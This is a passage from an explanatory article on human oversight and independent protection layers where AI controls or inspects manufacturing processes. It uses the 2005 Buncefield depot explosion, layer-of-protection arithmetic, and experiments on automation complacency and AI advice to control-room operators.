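# Human oversight and redundant detection layers in AI-controlled manufacturing

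## What AI controls in a factory and what can catch its errors

Human oversight of manufacturing is the work people do to keep the process safe and the product sound. They watch instruments, change settings, inspect the product and sign the records that let it leave the plant. Machines have long done some of this work, mostly by following rules written by engineers. Programs built from data now do some of it too, including parts that used to require human judgement. Removing a person from the process also removes a chance to notice errors. Engineers usually compensate by adding other ways to catch them, arranged so that no single fault can disable them all. Whether that keeps the risk acceptable depends largely on what the program controls and who gets hurt when it is wrong.

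### The control loop

A factory might make cough syrup in a tank that has to be kept at 70 °C. A thermometer in the tank sends its reading to a controller, a small computer, which compares the reading with 70 and opens or closes a valve on the steam line. The tank warms or cools, the thermometer sends a new reading, and the cycle repeats in what is called a control loop. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a manual from the US standards institute on computers that run physical equipment, calls a device like this thermometer a sensor, the valve an actuator and the target temperature a set point. The loop is closed because the valve's effect comes back to the controller as a new measurement. In an open loop, the valve would keep to an established setting whatever the tank's temperature, and in manual mode a person would turn it. Each cycle of a control loop takes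 from milliseconds to minutes. The ordinary computers and instruments that run the loop make up the process control system.

Controllers differ in how they get from a reading to a valve position. The commonest kind follows a fixed rule known as PID, for proportional-integral-derivative. If e is the gap between the set point and the measured temperature, then

valve position = K₁·e + K₂·(sum of e over time) + K₃·(rate of change of e)

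and an engineer tunes the three constants. The terms respond to the present error, the accumulated error and the direction in which the error is heading. Anyone with the three constants and the history of readings can work out by hand what the controller will do next.

Model predictive control uses a model, a set of equations that describe how the tank responds to steam. At each step, the program uses the model to test sequences of future valve moves, picks the one that best meets the control objective within stated limits, makes the first move and starts again. The model is the method's weak point. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model takes time and money to build, and that strongly nonlinear processes can make the optimisation hard to compute.

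A learned controller gets its rule from trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a penalty for each one (for missing the set point or wasting energy, for example), and adjusts itself until it has a policy that keeps the total penalty low. A policy maps the state of the process to an action. Because real batches are expensive, developers often do much of the training in a simulation. The result is commonly a neural network, which is a large set of numbers, so nobody can point to the line of code that keeps the tank below 80 °C.

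Bloor and colleagues note that standard formulations of reinforcement learning do not by themselves guarantee that the control loop will be stable or settle exactly on the set point. They write a safety limit as P[x ∈ X] ≥ 1 − δ, meaning that at each step the state x must lie inside the allowed region X with a probability of at least 1 − δ. A common approach to learning under constraints satisfies its limits only on average, which they judge insufficient for most engineering systems. For example, if nine batches run at 70 °C and one at 90 °C, the average of 72 °C is within a 75 °C limit, but the batch at 90 °C is still scorched.

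A learned program doesn't have to control the valve directly. The same survey describes designs in which the program tunes a PID controller or chooses set points for a model predictive controller that enforces the limits. This reduces the ways the program can go wrong, but the lower controller will still hold a bad set point if it is within the limits.

### Three jobs for AI

The three AI jobs that matter here are steering the process, inspecting the product, and writing or approving records. *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Manufacturing* (2023), a discussion paper that the US Food and Drug Administration expressly did not issue as policy, has examples from all three areas, but those for records are limited to analysing text.

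The paper describes programs that steer a process by combining live sensor data with a prediction of where it is going. An operator beside the syrup tank can smell burnt sugar, hear a pump rattle, or remember that fitters had the thermometer out that morning. A controller whose only input is the thermometer has none of this information. NIST calls human oversight and control essential in most safety-critical operations, and says complex systems need operators to make sure control actions serve the larger objective. In the same guide, NIST acknowledges that people may be unable to meet a process's timing requirements reliably. They also overlook slow changes and can miss one important alarm among fifty trivial ones.

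Inspection software analyses images of vials, labels or packaging and flags departures from the requirements. A human inspector may pull out a vial because the glass has an odd tint that no one has ever listed as a defect, while a classifier trained on examples of known defects may pass it. But inspectors tire, struggle to stay attentive when nearly every vial is good, and can disagree about the same particle. A program with frozen parameters and a fixed threshold applies the same rule to every image. That consistency is an advantage when the rule is right, but it also means the program will repeat any mistake the rule causes.

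The FDA paper's example of work on records is a program that reads complaints and deviation reports (accounts of departures from the set procedure) and looks for clusters of problems. Language models can also draft procedures, specifications and production records, or check a finished record for gaps. Someone who knows the plant can spot a record that is complete but false, such as one with a mixing step signed at a time when the mixer was disassembled. A program that has only the document can test whether the entries agree with one another, which is a weaker test. People are also poor at checking records, because they skim long ones and can easily sign a fluent draft. Errors in this work are harder to notice than errors in steering, because a wrong procedure sets off no alarm, and it may remove a check meant to catch mistakes in the other two jobs.

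How much a person can contribute depends on when they can act. Niazi (2025), in *Regulatory Perspectives for AI/ML Implementation in Pharmaceutical GMP Environments*, distinguishes between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. A human in the loop decides on each AI output before it takes effect. For example, the program proposes 72 °C and the operator accepts or refuses. A human on the loop watches while the program changes the setting itself, and can intervene. Nobody can approve a valve movement every half second, so in fast control a human can only be on the loop, or not involved at all. Approving a finished batch is slow enough to have a human in the loop.

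### Layers that catch errors

A protection layer is any device, program, procedure or person that prevents a process error, detects it or limits its harm. On the syrup tank, a mechanical stop that keeps the steam valve from opening fully is a preventive layer, and a high-temperature alarm is a detection layer. An interlock, which in chemical plants means a system that senses an abnormal condition and halts or corrects the process, both detects the problem and prevents its worst effects. Mitigation limits the harm once something has gone wrong. *Guidelines for initiating events and independent protection layers*, from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, gives two examples from a tank that leaks flammable liquid into the walled area around it. Closing valves when detectors sense vapour is active mitigation, and the wall, which keeps the liquid out of the groundwater,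 is passive mitigation.

Many hazardous plants add a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. NIST describes such systems as historically stand-alone and physically separate from process control. Some newer products combine the two functions, occasionally in a single device. This makes it easier for them to exchange information, but it also means that one failure can affect both.

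The syrup tank also shows how redundant layers can fail together. Suppose the factory adds redundancy by fitting a second thermometer with an alarm, so that two devices can detect the same overheating, but a technician calibrates both thermometers against the same faulty reference and both read ten degrees low. When the syrup is at 70, the controller reads 60 and adds steam, and the alarm stays silent. The calibration mistake has both caused the overheating and disabled the alarm that should have reported it. This is a common-cause failure. CCPS's glossary entry *Common cause failure* expressly includes cases in which the same cause starts the problem and disables the safeguard against it.

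Layers are independent when one layer's failure, or the cause of that failure, does not disable another. The factory could give the alarm its own power supply and wiring, and have someone else calibrate it with a different reference. Layers are diverse when they rely on different sensors, methods or teams, which makes them less likely to fail together. For example, a metal strip that bends with heat and mechanically cuts off the steam has no calibration file to corrupt and no software to crash. ENS's *Diversity*, an entry from the European Nuclear Society, describes the same principle in reactors, where designers use multiple safety devices based on different physical or technical principles. The principle also applies to software, since two inspection models trained on the same labelled images may well miss the same defect even though they are redundant.

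The causes that make several layers fail together are often mundane. In a safety bulletin, CCPS (2018) asks plant workers whether they could see well enough to start the emergency generator at night if the power cut had also put out the lights. It also warns that a single fire or flood can disable both primary and backup equipment kept in the same room. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes such failures as rare events that can significantly affect the availability of safety systems in nuclear plants. Because they are rare, a plant may run for years without learning how independent its layers are. Engineers need to know this because multiplying the layers' probabilities of failure on demand (the chance that each layer does not work when needed) gives the chance that all of them fail only if the layers are independent.

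A person can count as a layer on the same terms. The definition in CCPS's *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* covers "a device, system, or action" that can stop a scenario without being affected by the initiating event or by any other layer. It lists seven attributes: independence; functionality; integrity; reliability; validation, maintenance and auditing; access security; and management of change. An operator who reads the temperature off the controller's own screen does not meet the independence requirement, however alert she is, but she might if she used a hand-held thermometer.

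### Who gets hurt, and when

Errors in a factory cause two kinds of harm. Fires, toxic releases and injuries affect workers and neighbours. They are usually sudden and obvious, and the layers that guard against them have to act fast. A defective product harms the people who use it, somewhere else and perhaps months later.

With medicines, this second kind of harm can stay hidden even when the drug reaches the patient. Someone who takes a tablet usually cannot see, smell or feel whether it is safe or will work, according to FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*. Laboratory testing is of limited help because it destroys the tablets, so a maker may test only 100 from a batch of 2 million. If one tablet in a thousand is bad, that batch contains 2,000 bad tablets, and a random sample of 100 will miss all of them about nine times in ten. A recall comes after the drug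 has been distributed, and FDA writes that it cannot force a company to recall a drug, though it can warn the public and seize the drug.

### Good manufacturing practice

Because testing the finished product catches so little, regulators require manufacturers to build quality into each step. The legally backed rules for this are called good manufacturing practice (GMP, or CGMP in US documents, which add "current"). They cover buildings, equipment, training, raw materials, procedures and laboratories. FDA's *Drug Quality, Current Good Manufacturing Practice Inspections and Compliance* describes them as deliberately multilayered, with controls meant to detect and mitigate problems before they reach patients. US law treats a drug from a plant that breaks these rules as "adulterated", even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself.

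A critical quality attribute is a property, such as the dose in each tablet, that must stay within limits for the medicine to be safe and effective. Process validation is documented evidence that the process reliably makes product that meets its specification. The quality unit is the group with authority to approve or reject procedures, records and batches. Under the rules, the plant keeps a record of how it made each batch. The quality unit reviews that record, the test results and any unexplained discrepancy before allowing the batch onto the market, a decision called batch release. A reviewer can refuse, and production managers under pressure to ship are not supposed to be able to overrule the refusal.

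AI is hard to fit into process validation. Manufacturers now validate a model and update it through formal change control, but a model that keeps learning during production also keeps changing after it has been validated. In its discussion paper, FDA asked, among other things, when a company should notify the regulator of a change in such a model and how inspectors should examine one. It also noted that the more complex a model is, the harder it is to explain how a change in the inputs alters the output. The European Union's draft Annex 22 on AI in medicine production addresses the same difficulty.

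### What counts as acceptable risk

No set of layers brings risk to zero, so someone has to decide how much is tolerable. For medicines, the common reference is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023), which regulators and industry agreed through the International Council for Harmonisation. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Only some risk assessment tools treat detectability, the ability to discover that a hazard exists, as a separate factor. In the others it counts indirectly, because a control that finds a bad batch in time lowers the probability of harm. Judging whether a risk is acceptable therefore means weighing how severe the harm would be, how likely the failure is and how likely a person or a system is to detect it in time.

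Failure mode and effects analysis, a widely used tool, often turns risk into a score. A team rates each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the ratings. A wrong dose might get 9 × 2 × 8 = 144. A new sensor that checks every tablet might lower the last rating to 3 and the product to 54, without changing the severity. But the 3 is justified only to the extent that the sensor is independent of whatever caused the wrong dose. The guideline also warns that badly designed scoring scales introduce subjectivity.

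The European Medicines Agency's risk management guideline sets no universal threshold for acceptable risk. The level depends on many parameters, and decision makers should settle it case by case. The guideline counts loss of availability as a source of harm to patients, so a detection layer that rejects good medicine can do harm by contributing to shortages. New technology can reduce risk when it is fit for its intended use, but it can also introduce other risks that need control. Under the guideline, a company may not use risk management to justify a practice that the regulations would otherwise deem unacceptable, so a low risk score for an AI reviewer does not excuse a manufacturer from a human review that the law requires.

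## The Buncefield fuel depot, 2005: protection layers that were not independent

The Buncefield depot at Hemel Hempstead, north-west of London, stored petrol, diesel and aviation fuel delivered by pipeline. On 11 December 2005 a petrol tank there overflowed and the vapour exploded. AI played no part. In principle, the tank had several layers of protection against overfilling: a level gauge, three alarms, a separate shut-off switch and supervisors in a control room. But the gauge stuck, which kept the alarms from sounding and gave the supervisors a false reading. The shut-off switch also failed, because it lacked a padlock it needed to work.

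There are two main official accounts. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *The Buncefield Incident* (2008) collects the reports of an independent board. The regulators could not publish the underlying causes until the criminal proceedings ended in 2010, and they then did so in the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*. (COMAH stands for Control of Major Accident Hazards, the regulations that this authority enforces.)

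### The night of the overflow

Tank 912 could hold 6,000 cubic metres. At 18:50 on Saturday 10 December, unleaded petrol began to flow into it from a pipeline at about 550 cubic metres an hour. A gauge in the tank measured the level, and a computer system displayed it in the control room. Around midnight, staff closed the terminal to tankers and checked the stock. They finished by about 01:30 and reported nothing abnormal.

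At 03:05 the displayed level stopped rising at about two-thirds full, while petrol kept flowing into the tank. The gauging system had a "user" alarm that supervisors could set themselves and fixed "high" and "high-high" alarms above it, but all three took the level from the same gauge. Since the reading never reached their thresholds, none of them could sound. The supervisors relied on the alarms to know when to act, a habit also seen in experiments on people who supervise automation, so without an alarm they had no reason to look at the tank.

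Higher up, the tank had an independent high-level switch with its own way of sensing the petrol. It should have sounded a final alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines. It did neither, and by 05:37 petrol was spilling from the vents in the tank roof.

The petrol broke into droplets as it fell, and its lighter components evaporated. This chilled the damp air enough to form an ice mist, so security cameras recorded the spread of the otherwise invisible vapour. At 05:38 the mist was about a metre deep as it crossed the wall around the tank. Eight minutes later it was two metres deep and flowing in every direction. There was no wind to disperse it, and it grew to about 360 metres across. About seven minutes before the explosion, the branch of the pipeline that fed another depot closed and the flow into Tank 912 jumped to about 890 cubic metres an hour, but nobody told the supervisors.

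Tanker drivers and passers-by noticed the cloud and alerted staff. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firewater pump, and the cloud exploded almost immediately. The COMAH Competent Authority thinks a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud.

The two accounts disagree about how much petrol escaped, mostly because they differ on when the overflow began. In 2006 the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board estimated over 300 tonnes, or roughly 400,000 litres, while the regulators later estimated over 250,000 litres. The board calculated that the tank began to overflow at about 05:20, and 41 minutes of overflow at the recorded flow rates gives about 415,000 litres. Starting at 05:37 gives about 260,000 litres.

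The explosion injured 43 people and killed nobody. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days, and about 2,000 people had to leave the area. The industrial estate next door employed about 16,500 people, but few were at work at six on a Sunday morning.

### Why the gauge and the switch both failed

The gauge had stuck 14 times since 31 August, when the tank returned to service after maintenance. Sometimes a supervisor freed it by "stowing", raising the gauge to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times the depot called out its contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, whose staff never established the cause. Howard (2013), in *The Buncefield Incident*, observes that nobody seems to have considered replacing the gauge's servo head, although it stuck again after each visit. Supervisors logged only some of these faults, and the operations manager did not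 know how often the gauge failed.

The switch had a different defect. A deck floated on the petrol inside the tank, and if it rose too far it would lift a weight hanging from the switch. The weight would raise a magnet, which would trip an electrical contact. To test this without filling the tank, a technician raised a lever that had the same effect, then returned it to the horizontal. But the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had designed the switch so that it could also detect low levels, and for that purpose the lever could move down as well. On Tank 912 the lower position had no use, and putting the lever there disabled the switch.

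A padlock should have held the lever horizontal. TAV did not explain this to Motherwell, whose staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and installed the switch without it. After the periodic tests, they left the lever either in the lower position or free to drop into it. TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal.

The gauge was unreliable and the switch was often inoperable. Each weakness made the other more dangerous because it left the depot more dependent on the other device. The COMAH Competent Authority found that managers had never examined the two together. One supervisor had asked for a back-up switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable.

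The supervisors were a weak layer, mostly for reasons outside their control. They had one screen, and that night the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows for other tanks. They could not directly read the flow in two of the three pipelines, which other people controlled from elsewhere. The red emergency stop button on the display had never been connected, and several supervisors did not know this. They worked twelve-hour shifts, sometimes 84 hours in seven days, and there is evidence that they were confused that night about which pipeline was filling which tank.

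Data from other instruments indicated that the tank was still filling. The incoming petrol was warmer than the tank's contents, so the recorded temperature kept rising after the level reading froze. The pipeline company's computer showed that the delivery was continuing. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level reading did not match the filling data, but the depot had not upgraded.

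The layers meant to contain a spill failed too. Fuel and firefighting water leaked through the joints of the concrete walls around the tanks, ran off the site and contaminated groundwater. Fuel also drained into the lagoon meant to supply water to the firefighters, and the lagoon then overflowed and flooded the pump house. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *Buncefield response*, the courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs. Independent auditors had visited the depot before the accident, but they concentrated on whether a safety management system existed and did not check whether anyone used it.

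### Multiplying the layers

After the accident, a joint task group of industry and regulators proposed a common method for deciding how reliable an overfill system must be. UKOPA (2008), a paper from the British pipeline operators' association, names the method as layer of protection analysis, usually shortened to LOPA. An analyst takes one way an accident can start, estimates how often it happens, and multiplies by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each independent layer that could stop it:

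accident frequency = initiating frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

Take a tank like the one at Buncefield, with invented but plausible numbers. The gauge sticks during a delivery 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. An alarm calls an operator, who fails to stop the delivery one time in ten, so this layer has a PFD of 0.1. A separate switch has a PFD of 0.01. The expected frequency of overflow is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

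or once in 10,000 years. That holds only if the layers are independent of the gauge and of each other.

If the alarm takes its level reading from the stuck gauge, it cannot sound. Its PFD in this scenario is therefore 1, and it gets no credit, however diligent the operator is. The calculated frequency becomes 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, ten times higher. Analysts have to judge layers separately for each initiating event, because the same alarm may deserve full credit in another scenario, such as an operator sending petrol to the wrong tank while the gauge is working.

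Now suppose the company replaces the operator with an AI detector, trains it on years of tank records and feeds it from the same gauge. In trials with a working gauge, it catches 99 of every 100 dangerous rises. When the gauge sticks at two-thirds full, the detector receives only a steady reading of two-thirds. For this scenario, the PFD is 1 again and the overflow frequency is still 0.001 a year. Gauge readings alone cannot show whether an abrupt end to the rise is a fault, because the reading also stops rising when someone diverts the delivery or when tankers draw petrol out as fast as it comes in.

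| Layers on the example tank | PFD of alarm or detector | PFD of switch | Overflows per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alarm with its own sensor | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Operator alarm fed by the stuck gauge | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| AI detector fed by the stuck gauge | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Either of these, with the switch disabled | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

A detector with access to the pipeline flow or the tank temperature could be given some credit, because those readings remain useful when the level gauge fails. The credit would come from the additional sensors, since a conventional program with the same readings would also catch a gauge stuck like the one on Tank 912 by subtracting the expected level from the displayed one.

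The last row of the table is closest to what happened, but even that row makes Buncefield's protection look better than it was. The gauge stuck 14 times in 102 days, a rate of about 50 a year, which is 500 times the figure in the example. Most of these incidents did no harm, because a supervisor noticed or the tank was not close to full. But an analyst who took 0.1 from a generic table would have badly underestimated how often this gauge stuck.

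### Proof tests and safety integrity levels

The switch's PFD of 0.01 has to come from somewhere. A switch that acts only in an emergency can break without anyone noticing, and it stays broken until someone tests it. Engineers call such a check a proof test. If hidden failures occur at a rate λ and tests happen at intervals of T, about λT failures occur in each interval. On average a failure happens halfway through, so the device is dead for T/2. The fraction of time for which it is dead is therefore

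PFD ≈ λT/2

provided λT is small. A switch that fails 0.02 times a year has a PFD of 0.01 with a yearly test. Testing every three months reduces this to 0.0025, and testing every five years raises it to 0.05.

The formula holds only if each test finds every fault and leaves the device working. Suppose the technician leaves the switch disabled after one test in fifty. It is then disabled for one interval in fifty, which adds 0.02 to the PFD whether the tests are yearly or monthly. With quarterly tests the total is about 0.0225, most of it from careless resetting rather than wear. At Buncefield the periodic test itself left the lever unsecured, and more testing would not have helped. The main standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A note in the IEC (2003) edition advises engineers to design test facilities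 so that using them is as unlikely as practicable to cause dangerous failures.

The same standard sorts safety functions that act on demand into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by their average PFD. The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the PFD.

| SIL | Average PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to less than 0.1 | more than 10, up to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to less than 0.01 | more than 100, up to 1,000 |
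| 3 | 0.0001 to less than 0.001 | more than 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to less than 0.0001 | more than 10,000, up to 100,000 |

The example switch, at 0.01, is at the more reliable end of SIL 1. Single functions at SIL 4 are rare in the process industry, and the IEC tells companies to avoid needing one where they reasonably can, because SIL 4 performance is hard to achieve and harder to maintain. It suggests changing the process or adding layers instead.

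In another note, the IEC concedes that engineers can assess many systematic causes of failure only qualitatively. A systematic cause is a mistake in design, installation or procedure. The missing padlock is a good example because it has no meaningful annual failure rate. Most failures of an AI detector would also be systematic. A frozen model does not wear out the way a valve does, and a proof test that replays familiar data will not reveal the inputs the model gets wrong.

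### When layers share a cause

Between full independence and complete dependence on one gauge there is a large middle ground. The beta-factor model is a simple way to handle it. It assigns a fraction β of each layer's failures to causes that disable both layers at once and treats the rest as independent. For two layers with the same PFD:

chance that both fail ≈ β × PFD + [(1 − β) × PFD]²

With a PFD of 0.01 and β of 5%, this comes to 0.0005 + 0.00009, or about 0.0006. Treating the layers as independent gives 0.0001. The two layers fail together about once in 1,700 demands instead of once in 10,000, and most of those joint failures come from the 5% that share a cause.

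In this model, adding a third identical layer barely helps if the same causes would disable it too. The probability that all three layers fail independently is close to zero, but the 0.0005 probability of a shared failure remains. Only making the layers more separate or more diverse reduces β. Engineers usually have to estimate β by judgement, because few plants have enough common-cause failures to measure it. It would probably be well above 5% for two AI detectors trained on the same records and fed by the same instruments.

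A network connection can also be a shared cause of failure. In 2017 a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut down unexpectedly, and investigators found malware in the controllers of its safety instrumented system. These controllers were separate from the ones that ran the process, but intruders had reached them through the plant's networks. An intruder with access to both sets of controllers could upset the process and disable the layer that should shut it down. The incident caused no explosion, and it is better evidence that such attacks are possible than of how often they happen. The beta-factor model also fits them poorly, because an attacker can choose to make two layers fail on the same day.

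### The limit on credit for the control system

Companies often put alarms and automatic corrections in the ordinary process control system, since the computers are already there. The IEC allows a company to count this system as a protection layer. Under the 2003 edition of its standard, the company can claim only a risk reduction factor below 10, unless it designs the system to the requirements for safety systems. The analyst must also assume that a control system makes at least 0.00001 dangerous errors an hour, or about 0.09 a year.

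The 2016 edition sets the cap at 10 or less and also limits how many times one analysis can count the system. Ed Marszal, a consultant who sits on an American committee for the standard, explains the rules in a podcast from his company, Kenexis. He uses the example of a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes, which can overheat and burst if the flow drops. The control system regulates the flow, turns the flame down when the flow is low, and sounds an alarm when the tubes get hot. If a pump failure causes the problem, the company may claim credit for both the flame reduction and the operator's response to the alarm, provided they are sufficiently separate. If the control system itself causes the problem, the company may claim credit for only one. In practice that is the alarm response, because the flame reduction usually relies on the same flow sensor that failed.

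Many control systems have a "hot backup", a spare controller that takes over if the main controller detects a fault in itself. The standard does not count the two as independent, because the backup never takes over if the fault goes undetected, and because they share components and firmware.

All of this applies to an AI controller housed in the process control system. Suppose such a controller runs the delivery to the example tank, and its errors are treated as an initiating event. The analyst must assume at least 0.09 dangerous errors a year, however good the controller's record in trials. If an AI detector and an operator alarm run on the same system, the analyst can count only one of them, and only if it has its own level sensor. That layer can reduce the overflow frequency by a factor of 10 at most. With the separate switch as well, the frequency is 0.09 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.00009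 a year. The standard does not permit counting both the detector and the alarm, which would give a figure ten times lower.

The cap applies even to a detector that misses only one event in a thousand, because it reflects everything the detector depends on, including the processor, the network, the database and the engineers who can alter its settings. At Buncefield, any member of the control room staff could change the alarm thresholds, although nothing suggests that this contributed to the accident. To claim more than 10, the company would have to design the system to the safety standard, and whether a learned model can meet such requirements depends on the rules on AI in safety functions.

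### How far to trust the result

Critics of layer of protection analysis say that it produces precise-looking answers from poor inputs. The frequencies of initiating events often come from generic tables or from estimates made in meetings, and the probabilities of failure on demand assume well-maintained equipment. The method multiplies these figures together, which compounds their errors. Analysts also have an incentive to count layers as independent, because each extra layer they can claim saves the company from buying a better one.

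After Buncefield, fuel companies had until June 2007 to complete their assessments of tank overflow. UKOPA reports that regulators checked a sample and found fundamental errors. The Health and Safety Executive commissioned a closer look by Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. Reviewers of the industry's studies raised problems with data quality and with inconsistent treatment of dependencies between initiating events and protection layers.

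Defenders reply that the method only needs to be accurate to within about a factor of ten and that its rules are deliberately cautious. Marszal says in the Kenexis podcast that he has checked the limit of two functions per control system using fault trees, which trace every combination of component failures that leads to an accident and account for shared parts. He found that two functions sharing only the central processor can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but three cannot reduce it by a factor of 1,000. He also recommends that instrument engineers review the claimed layers for shared causes of failure after the main study. His company sells fault-tree software, so he has an interest in the comparison, though the reasoning is standard.

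The check is useful for shared hardware. It is less useful for inputs, because a fault tree uses the same kind of failure rates and can include a missing padlock only if somebody has thought of one. For a tank like 912, the better safeguard is to compare the assumed rates with operating experience. The IEC requires companies to check whether dangerous failures and demands on the safety system occur as often as the analysis assumed. Buncefield's electronic defect log could have supplied some of those figures, but it did not include the 14 times the gauge stuck.

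## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

A risk analyst who gives a human supervisor a PFD of 0.1 assumes that the supervisor will fail one time in ten. The real failure rate may be higher, depending a good deal on how the automation behaves and what else the supervisor has to do. Psychologists have measured some of these effects, often in simulated cockpits and control rooms.

### What automation leaves for people to do

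The usual starting point is *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She observed that designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can and leave people the tasks they cannot automate. Operators must then monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

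Taking over from an automated controller requires practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new temperature with a few well-timed changes, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. This skill fades without use, so someone who has spent years watching a controller may be a novice again when he has to work the valve himself. He may also struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own last correction. People usually take over when something is already wrong, so an operator who is out of practice has to handle a situation that requires more skill than usual.

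People also forget what they know about a plant if they never use that knowledge. Bainbridge reported a concern that the operators of her day were relying on experience from running their plants by hand, which later generations would not have. An operator who was 25 when she wrote is now 68. It also takes time to learn the plant's current state. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who starts paying attention only when an alarm goes off has to act without that preparation.

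Bainbridge cited 1950 research on vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm is broken, and nobody at Buncefield did.

Automation can also hide a problem until it is too late. Suppose scale slowly blocks the steam line to a tank of cough syrup. The controller opens the valve a little further each day, which keeps the temperature at 70 °C until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate. An operator working the valve by hand would probably have noticed much earlier. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor unusual movements like the valve's and to fail obviously.

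Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. If a company installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person and do so faster, the operator cannot verify each decision as it happens. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and Bainbridge asked how he could do even that if the computer was installed because human judgement was inadequate.

Her paper draws on other people's studies and on examples such as a plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless a manager was present. It contains no new experiment, but ten years later a group with NASA funding tested its claim about monitoring.

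### Why steady automation makes people stop looking

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the experimenters measured how well participants caught them.

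The experimenters defined the routine's reliability as the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine had alternating reliability. When monitoring was the only task, however, participants detected failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability.

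That last result rules out the simplest explanation, that the failures were hard to see. A better explanation is how people divide their attention. Each glance at the monitoring display takes time away from the tracking and fuel tasks, and someone who has watched the routine behave the same way for 20 minutes has little reason to expect anything new from another glance. They have more reason to check a routine that keeps changing. The constant-reliability conditions included one where reliability was consistently low, so the danger comes partly from automation being predictable, not only from its being reliable.

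Factory operators are probably more tempted to stop checking, because failures are rarer. If a controller makes one dangerous error a month, an operator who checks it every minute of a 12-hour shift, every day, will make about 21,600 checks to catch one error. A frozen AI model is also likely to behave steadily for long periods, which is the condition that produced complacency in the experiment. But plant operators have more at stake than volunteers in a simulator, and some have little to do besides monitoring. Participants who had little else to do did well in the experiment, but its sessions lasted only half an hour, which is about the limit Bainbridge gave for human vigilance.

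*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review published in 2010, reports that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely on a decision aid instead of one's own checking. This bias leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of omission by signing a batch record without spotting a missing test that the program also missed. An operator makes an error of commission by following the program's wrong recommendation of 80 °C even though a second thermometer already reads high. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals. A manufacturer that asks two people to approve the same AI output therefore shouldn't count them as two independent layers, since the output can mislead both.

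### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

A more recent set of experiments is closer to manufacturing. Researchers at Technological University Dublin, the Polytechnic University of Turin and other institutions built a control room around a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Most of their volunteers were master's students in chemical engineering.

The AI in these experiments advised the person, who operated the controls. According to *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), a probabilistic model built from expert knowledge and the plant's physical equations looked for faults and picked the relevant steps from the procedure. Where a step needed an exact setting, a program trained by reinforcement learning proposed one. The screen showed that setting only if it fell within the range the probabilistic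 model recommended, and otherwise showed just the range. In one fault, for example, the model recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour and the trained program proposed 5.6.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest analysis, which used data from 87 of 92 participants divided into four groups of 23. The first group had basic alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarm prioritisation, which filters out less critical alarms. The third had prioritisation and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus the AI. Each participant faced three faults. Two were problems with the nitrogen that maintains pressure in the methanol tank. The third was a cooling failure that set off a flood of alarms, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute, by which time a colleague in the plant was supposed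 to have fixed the cause.

| Support added | The two tank faults | The alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm prioritisation | Fewer alarms in one, otherwise little change | Fewer errors; participants held off overheating for longer |
| On-screen procedures | Faster response in one | No significant change in errors |
| AI advice | Faster reaction and recovery in both | No significant change in errors |

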